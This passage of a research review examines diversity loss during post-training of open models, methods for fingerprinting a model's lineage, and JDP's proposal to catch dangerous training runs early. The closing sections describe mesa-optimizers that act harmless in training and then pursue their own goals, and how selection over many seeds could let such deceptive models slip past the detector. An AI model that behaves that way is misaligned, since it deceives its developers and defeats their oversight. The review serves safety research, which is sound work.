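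Hamilton's study offers little support for Gwern's ranking, since text-davinci-003 was an RLHF model and did not show the repetition. Hamilton attributed the change in gpt-3.5-turbo to too much alignment training, but the study included no base model, so it can't separate the effect of that training from earlier differences between the models. Also, nobody had documented the base model of davinci-instruct-beta.

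### Where FeedME's examples came from

Even with the right base model, FeedME may be harder to isolate than its name suggests, because some model first had to write the highly rated outputs in its training data. When asked which models wrote them, Jan Leike, a co-author of Ouyang and colleagues' paper, said that OpenAI had used several models it had trained earlier, and that base models had probably written hardly any of the samples.

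He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some were RLHF models that tended to give noncommittal answers, and labelers liked those answers, FeedME would have trained text-davinci-002 to give them too. RLHF would then have indirectly caused the behavior, even though OpenAI never trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The samples could equally have come from models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, or from earlier rounds of FeedME.

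The Conjecture researchers thought text-davinci-003 was evidence against the idea that text-davinci-002 had copied its habits from RLHF models, because text-davinci-003 was an RLHF model and did not collapse on janus's prompt. But OpenAI released text-davinci-003 after text-davinci-002, so it can't have written the examples text-davinci-002 was trained on, and earlier RLHF models may have behaved differently. Overfitting is another possible cause. The post's author noted that Ouyang and colleagues had found that labelers preferred a supervised model that had overfitted its training data. If OpenAI also let text-davinci-002 overfit during FeedME training, that alone could have made it overconfident.

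Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without seeing FeedME's training data. It is more practical to study models whose developers have published the data and saved a copy of the model after each stage of training.

### What happens at each stage in open models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this. Their models typically go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In RLVR, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct. OpenAI listed a different method, PPO-based RLHF, for text-davinci-003. DPO is the closest of the three to that method and comes from the same KL-penalized objective.

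Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested two generations of OLMo, a family of fully open models. They generated 50 stories with each version of the models for each of 53 story prompts from a Reddit forum. Because base models often stray from the task, each story began with the first 20 tokens of a human one. Variety fell after both SFT and DPO, while RLVR had little further effect. DPO caused the largest drop in how much of the range of human stories the models' stories covered.

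They also tested the finished instruction models in two formats, and the models wrote less varied stories in a chat format than when continuing plain text. Similarly, janus's Python prompt had lost most of its effect inside a chat. Comparing a base model on plain text with its descendant in a chat therefore measures the effect of the format as well as the training.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss at SFT. They asked versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, to continue poems, and scored diversity by how far apart the poems' embeddings were. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT removed about 54% of the original diversity, and DPO then removed about 48% of what was left.

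*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 across 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The Think models learned to reason at length from examples written by two other models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their examples came from a wider range of sources. The developers made the RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity, again measured with embeddings, remained after each stage.

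| Models | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (Zhang and colleagues) | 46% | 24% | Not given |
| Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (Karouzos and colleagues) | No SFT | No DPO | 93% |

The developers started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT, which had left it with only 38% of the base model's diversity. The Instruct data therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62%. Someone who compared the Instruct row only with the base model would wrongly conclude that the data had caused a 38% loss. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources explains the recovery, but acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may also have an effect.

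SFT can move diversity in either direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and reports that some models start out more varied than the data they should match. The effect of DPO also depends on the training that came before it. DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct models but by only 4 in the Think models, which had little diversity left.

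The RL-Zero models were trained by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, yet they kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. That makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning always destroys variety, or that only a KL penalty prevents it. But these models had also improved little. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school math problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. Training that barely changes a model's answers would leave most of their variety intact. The rewards also came mostly from automatic checks, so the result is weak evidence about training with a reward model fitted to human preferences.

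These studies also support Gwern's point about entropy. When the Olmo 3 Think model wrote stories, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) introduces a measure close to what Gwern had asked for. A separate base model reads several responses to the same prompt, and the measure records how surprising the last one is after the others. If every story ends at a wedding, the base model can easily predict the last wedding, however it is worded. The score also includes a term for coherence, so that random text doesn't count as varied. With ten responses per prompt, the score fell after every stage of OLMo 2's training, including RLVR.

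Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers. On a coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of the original loss came from eliminating wrong programs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. A drop in diversity is more worrying for poems and contested questions, where there is no single right answer.

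### Preference data as a cause

Zhang and colleagues also proposed that the problem begins with the raters. People tend to like text that feels familiar, so raters may prefer a typical answer to an unusual one of equal quality. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset, using only pairs that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the response that a base model assigned a higher probability.

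"Verbalized Sampling" models the reward as an answer's true quality plus α times the log of its probability under the base model, so an α of zero would mean no bias toward answers the base model finds likely. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Under the RLHF objective, the best model then gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to π₀(y)^γ, where π₀ is the base model's probability, γ = 1 + α/β, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If α equals β, γ is 2, and an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, as it would if the base model were sampled at temperature 0.5. This would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect training.

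If the model can still give other answers, a different prompt might elicit them. Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses with a probability for each, which kept the diversity of Tulu 3's poems at around 30% throughout training, about two-thirds of the base model's level. The probabilities may not be necessary, however. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for all the answers at once works about as well or better. When GPT-4o gave 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

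Typicality can explain only part of the lost diversity. More than half of Tulu 3's diversity disappeared during SFT, before the model had seen any preference pairs. Ratings can influence SFT too, as in FeedME, where labelers chose which outputs OpenAI used. But a bias toward typical answers acts like a lower temperature, so it can't explain text-davinci-002's preference for 97 either.

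## Later tests of whether models keep a fingerprint of their origin

janus's post also contained two larger ideas. One was janus's hypothesis that a model's response to a glitch token depends on its initialization, the random values of its weights before training. The other came from a researcher known as JDP, who wrote a section of the post and whose thinking had inspired the experiment. JDP hoped that developers could recognize a dangerous model early in training from its outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and stop the run.

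### Why the experiment could not test initialization

janus thought that a glitch token's embedding might happen to start out close to that of an ordinary word such as "distribute," which the model would then confuse with the token. If so, models with different starting values should make unrelated mistakes.

But OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 from the finished code-davinci-002, so the Instruct model started with all of the base model's trained weights, not just its initial ones. The base model's tendency to answer "disperse" could have come from its initialization, its training text or the order in which it saw that text, and the Instruct model would have inherited the tendency in all three cases.

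A proper test needs base models that differ only in their starting values. Developers generate these values from a seed, a number that fixes the output of a random number generator, so researchers who train their own models can change only the seed.

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell apart text from three 1-billion-parameter models they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The models continued the opening words of web pages, and the classifier identified which model had written each text 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 46.1% when the order of the training data also differed. The same kind of classifier reached 85% on six public models from different developers, where guessing would give 16.7%.

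In longer runs of up to a trillion tokens, models with different starting values became harder to tell apart. Initialization therefore seems to have a small effect on how models handle ordinary text, and this effect seems to shrink with more training. That does not rule out janus's hypothesis, which concerned inputs that the models had barely been trained on.

### How SeedPrints tells seeds apart

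Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, tested models on inputs that no training text could contain. Their method compares two models in four steps:

1. Feed both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings.
2. List the outputs to which each model gives the lowest average scores, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each remaining output, rank the inputs by how strongly each model favors that output, and compare the two rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of input pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.
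4. Check whether the values of τ are higher than those from random numbers. A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence of a shared origin.

An untrained glitch token's embedding is itself close to a random vector, so this test resembles janus's experiment more than a test on web pages does.

Tong and colleagues trained small models in the style of Meta's LLaMA from four seeds, using about 10 billion tokens of web text. They ran the comparison on the models' output scores and on their hidden states, the internal values a model uses to compute those scores. The table gives the range of p-values.

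| Models compared | Output scores | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models with different seeds | 0.21 to 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.68 |
| A trained model and its own untrained version | 0.001 to 0.007 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 |
| A trained model and an untrained model with a different seed | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.035 to 0.49 |

A trained model and its untrained version share only their initialization, so the low p-values between them are evidence that starting values leave a lasting trace. The trace is extremely faint. In a related measurement with 10,000 random inputs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between trained and untrained models was only about 0.006, which means that about 50.3% of input pairs had the same order in both models, compared with 50% expected by chance.

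Such a faint trace is unlikely to explain janus's clear matches, which had ratios in the hundreds. Those matches much more likely came from the trained weights that the Instruct models inherited.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, investigated why untrained models predict some tokens more often than others. They gave random token sequences to an untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its top prediction was token 23062 for 4% to 6% of the sequences with one random seed, and token 20694 for 5% to 10% with another. If the model predicted every token equally often, each would be the top prediction for about 0.002% of the sequences.

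According to Li and colleagues, the cause is a type of layer that applies a function that treats positive and negative numbers differently. This pushes the internal representations of unrelated inputs in a shared direction. Attention layers, which mix information from different positions in the text, strengthen the effect. The seed determines the direction, and the tokens whose output vectors happen to point the same way get the highest scores. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where no token ranked first for more than 0.09% of sequences.

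Li and colleagues used the same embeddings for every seed to keep the tokens comparable, so the differences must have come from the layers in between. By contrast, janus had suggested that the positions of the embeddings mattered. These studies support the broader idea that initialization leaves a trace, but none involved asking models with different seeds to repeat a glitch token.

Tong and colleagues also checked whether a fingerprint survives further training. They trained one copy of a model further on children's stories and another on computer code. Both copies matched the original with p-values close to zero, while models from a different seed, given the same stories or code, did not match. Among public descendants of Meta's Llama-2-7B, three with less than 2 billion tokens of further training had p-values below 10⁻⁴⁰. Code Llama, with 500 billion, had a p-value of 0.002, which is still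 below the threshold.

These descendants inherited trained weights, so the comparisons test lineage, as janus's did, and provide little evidence about initialization. In the ICLR version of their paper, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that lineage is considerably easier to detect after fine-tuning, and that earlier evaluations may therefore have given a false sense of safety.

Outsiders could not have used SeedPrints on OpenAI's models, because the auditor has to insert vectors directly into both models and read their full output scores or hidden states, which in practice requires the weights. Tracing a model to its initialization also requires a copy of it from before training.

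### Inferring ancestry from outputs

Other researchers have also tried to identify a model's ancestor from its outputs, as janus did, and have measured how often they were wrong. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMPrint, which searches for prompts that expose a base model's arbitrary preferences, whereas janus relied on tokens that models already mishandled.

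Each prompt asks for a random word and ends with a string of tokens that an algorithm has tuned to a particular pair of words. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the base model's scores for the two words, the algorithm minimizes

−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻|

where σ is the logistic function. The first term rewards a preference for the first word, and the second, weighted by α, keeps that preference slight. An unrelated model has no particular reason to share such a slight preference. A further term makes all other words unlikely.

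Fine-tuning can easily reverse a slight preference, so LLMPrint uses about 300 prompts and counts how many preferences a suspect model shares with the base model. It classifies the suspect as a descendant if that count is far enough above the average for models known to be unrelated. The experiment by janus had no such threshold.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint with five open base models, 463 models that developers had trained further, and 233 quantized models, whose weights are stored with less precision to save memory. With access to token probabilities, LLMPrint identified 90% to 97% of each base model's further-trained descendants and 88% to 96% of its quantized ones. It wrongly matched at most 0.6% of unrelated models. With text alone, it identified 81% to 98% of descendants and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. In a test with Llama-3-8B, limiting access to the probabilities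 of the 20 most likely tokens made little difference.

These results are much better than janus's weaker matches would suggest, but the method requires more access. The algorithm needs the base model's weights, though not the suspect model's, to tune the prompts. The unrelated models in the test also all came from the other four base models. It would be harder to distinguish two base models that one developer had trained on similar data, which was the problem with davinci and code-davinci-002.

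A much cheaper approach uses the same kind of question that had exposed text-davinci-002's preference for 97. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number, a favorite color or the result of a coin flip. The survey used ten tasks in four languages and repeated most questions 30 times. It was completed in July 2026 and cost $34.44.

Bruckner compared the models' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Two halves of one model's answers to a question typically differed by 0.075, while answers from different models differed by 0.489. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor, the family was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

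Some of the method's results suggested where a model came from. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to one of Alibaba's open Qwen models as two samples from a single model usually are. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek model, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But a model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner concluded that heavy further training can erase the signal.

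The same problem seems to apply to OpenAI's early models. The random numbers from text-davinci-002 looked unrelated to those from code-davinci-002, so comparing them would have missed the link that the glitch token revealed. Bruckner's survey excluded base models, so it can't show how often this happens.

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested a signal that is even easier to collect, the number of tokens that many APIs report for a prompt. If two models divide text into tokens the same way, their counts should differ only by a constant, which reflects any hidden text the API adds. Chen sent 30 texts to each pair of models and calculated the share of texts that showed the most common difference in counts.

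On the 12 pairs of models that Chen used to develop the test, a threshold of 0.725 perfectly separated same-family pairs from different-family pairs. Chen then fixed the threshold and tried 12 new pairs in August 2026. Six of them gave no usable data, mostly because of rate limits and missing counts. Among the other six, the test correctly classified both different-family pairs but missed two of the four same-family pairs. With so few pairs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%.

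Chen's family labels come from product names, which don't prove ancestry. Token counts are a poor guide to ancestry anyway, because unrelated models, such as GPT-J and GPT-3, can share a tokenizer. The study also gives reason for caution about janus's method, because Chen's test looked perfect until it was tried on new models, and janus never tried a fixed procedure on new models.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *SoK*, testing eight methods on LeafBench, a collection of 149 models. They measured each method's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen descendant a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two methods that compare weights directly scored 0.994 and 0.995, while four that use only outputs scored between 0.581 and 0.712. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated models, the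 output methods identified only 23% to 36% of descendants.

The output methods did worse when the ancestor was a base model than when it was instruction-trained. TRAP, which had the highest AUC of the four, scored 0.545 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.839 for the instruction-trained version. Shao and colleagues think the more varied text of base models obscures the signal. janus had avoided this difficulty by reading probabilities. LeafBench did not include LLMPrint or Bruckner's method, so its low scores show only that these four methods are weak and don't establish a limit on what outputs can reveal.

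All these methods look for patterns that nobody put into the model on purpose, whereas *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses glitch tokens to add one deliberately. The model is fine-tuned to give chosen outputs in response to under-trained tokens, so that its owner can later recognize a copy by entering the same tokens. Shao and colleagues would call this a watermark, and reserve the word "fingerprint" for traces that already exist. A watermark would not have helped janus, because OpenAI had already trained the models and had no known reason to mark them.

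### JDP's plan to stop dangerous training runs

JDP was interested in models' ancestry, but he also worried about models that acquire goals of their own during training, which AI safety researchers call mesa-optimizers. Such a model might do what its developers wanted while in training, then pursue a different goal once it was beyond their control. On familiar inputs it would give the same answers as a harmless model, because training rewards both for the same answers.

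JDP argued that unfamiliar inputs might reveal the difference. A model processes a meaningless string with the same machinery it uses for an ordinary question, so its odd answer carries some information about that machinery. He proposed that developers identify the characteristic outputs of dangerous models at a small, safe scale, check a larger model for them early in training, and restart with a new seed if they find a match.

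The plan depends on several premises. Training runs must be able to end in different basins, which are regions of possible weights where the model's error, or loss, is low, with regions of higher loss between them. To see whether two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ share a basin, researchers can average their weights and measure the barrier:

L((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − (L(θ₁) + L(θ₂))/2

where L is the loss on text the models have not seen. A barrier near zero suggests a shared basin. Many barriers are misleading, because two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so researchers first have to line the neurons up. JDP expected some real barriers to remain and to separate models that generalize in different ways. He also expected a model to settle into its basin early, and larger models to have few fundamentally new ways of generalizing.

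He thought a model would find this check hard to evade. At that stage, it would not yet be clever enough to imitate a harmless model's mistakes. A model that withheld its best guess on unfamiliar inputs would also do worse in training than one that gave it. And because developers would abandon a run that failed the check, the model would have no chance to learn to evade it.

Several commenters found the idea promising, and one also listed ways it could fail. The fingerprints in janus's experiment distinguished base models that might differ only in meaningless ways, so a useful detector would have to ignore many harmless differences. A model's initialization might also have little effect on whether it becomes dangerous. If the danger comes from the data or the training method, a new seed will probably lead to the same result.

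The commenter's third concern was that training might favor deception so strongly that developers would have to try an enormous number of seeds. Repeated selection would then favor deceptive models that the detector mistakenly passes. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 runs produce a deceptive model, and that the detector catches 99% of these and never rejects a safe one. About ten deceptive models and one safe model would pass, so about 91% of the models that passed would be deceptive.

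Developers would also need a model to take the fingerprint from, one that they knew was deceptive but that was too weak to do harm. Another commenter doubted that all dangerous models would share a signature, and a third pointed out that researchers had studied basins only in models much smaller than the best ones of the time.

SeedPrints supports one small part of JDP's reasoning by showing that something present at the start of training can remain detectable on strange inputs. However, it identified seeds without showing that the models generalized differently in any way that mattered. The commenter had feared this kind of fingerprint, which picks up differences with no known connection to danger. JDP also needed a fingerprint that carried over from small models to large ones, but a seed's fingerprint belongs to one size of model because a larger model has different starting values.

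The methods for finding a model's ancestor are even further from what he needed, because a harmless model and a dangerous one trained from the same base model should both match it. LLMPrint succeeds because it can still identify a base model after many kinds of further training, so it misses much of what that training changes.

To test JDP's proposal, researchers could train many small models on data that fit two different rules equally well, and record which rule each model followed on new cases. They could then check whether outputs from early in training predicted which rule a model trained with a new seed would follow, and whether the same signs were predictive in larger models. None of these studies included such an experiment.
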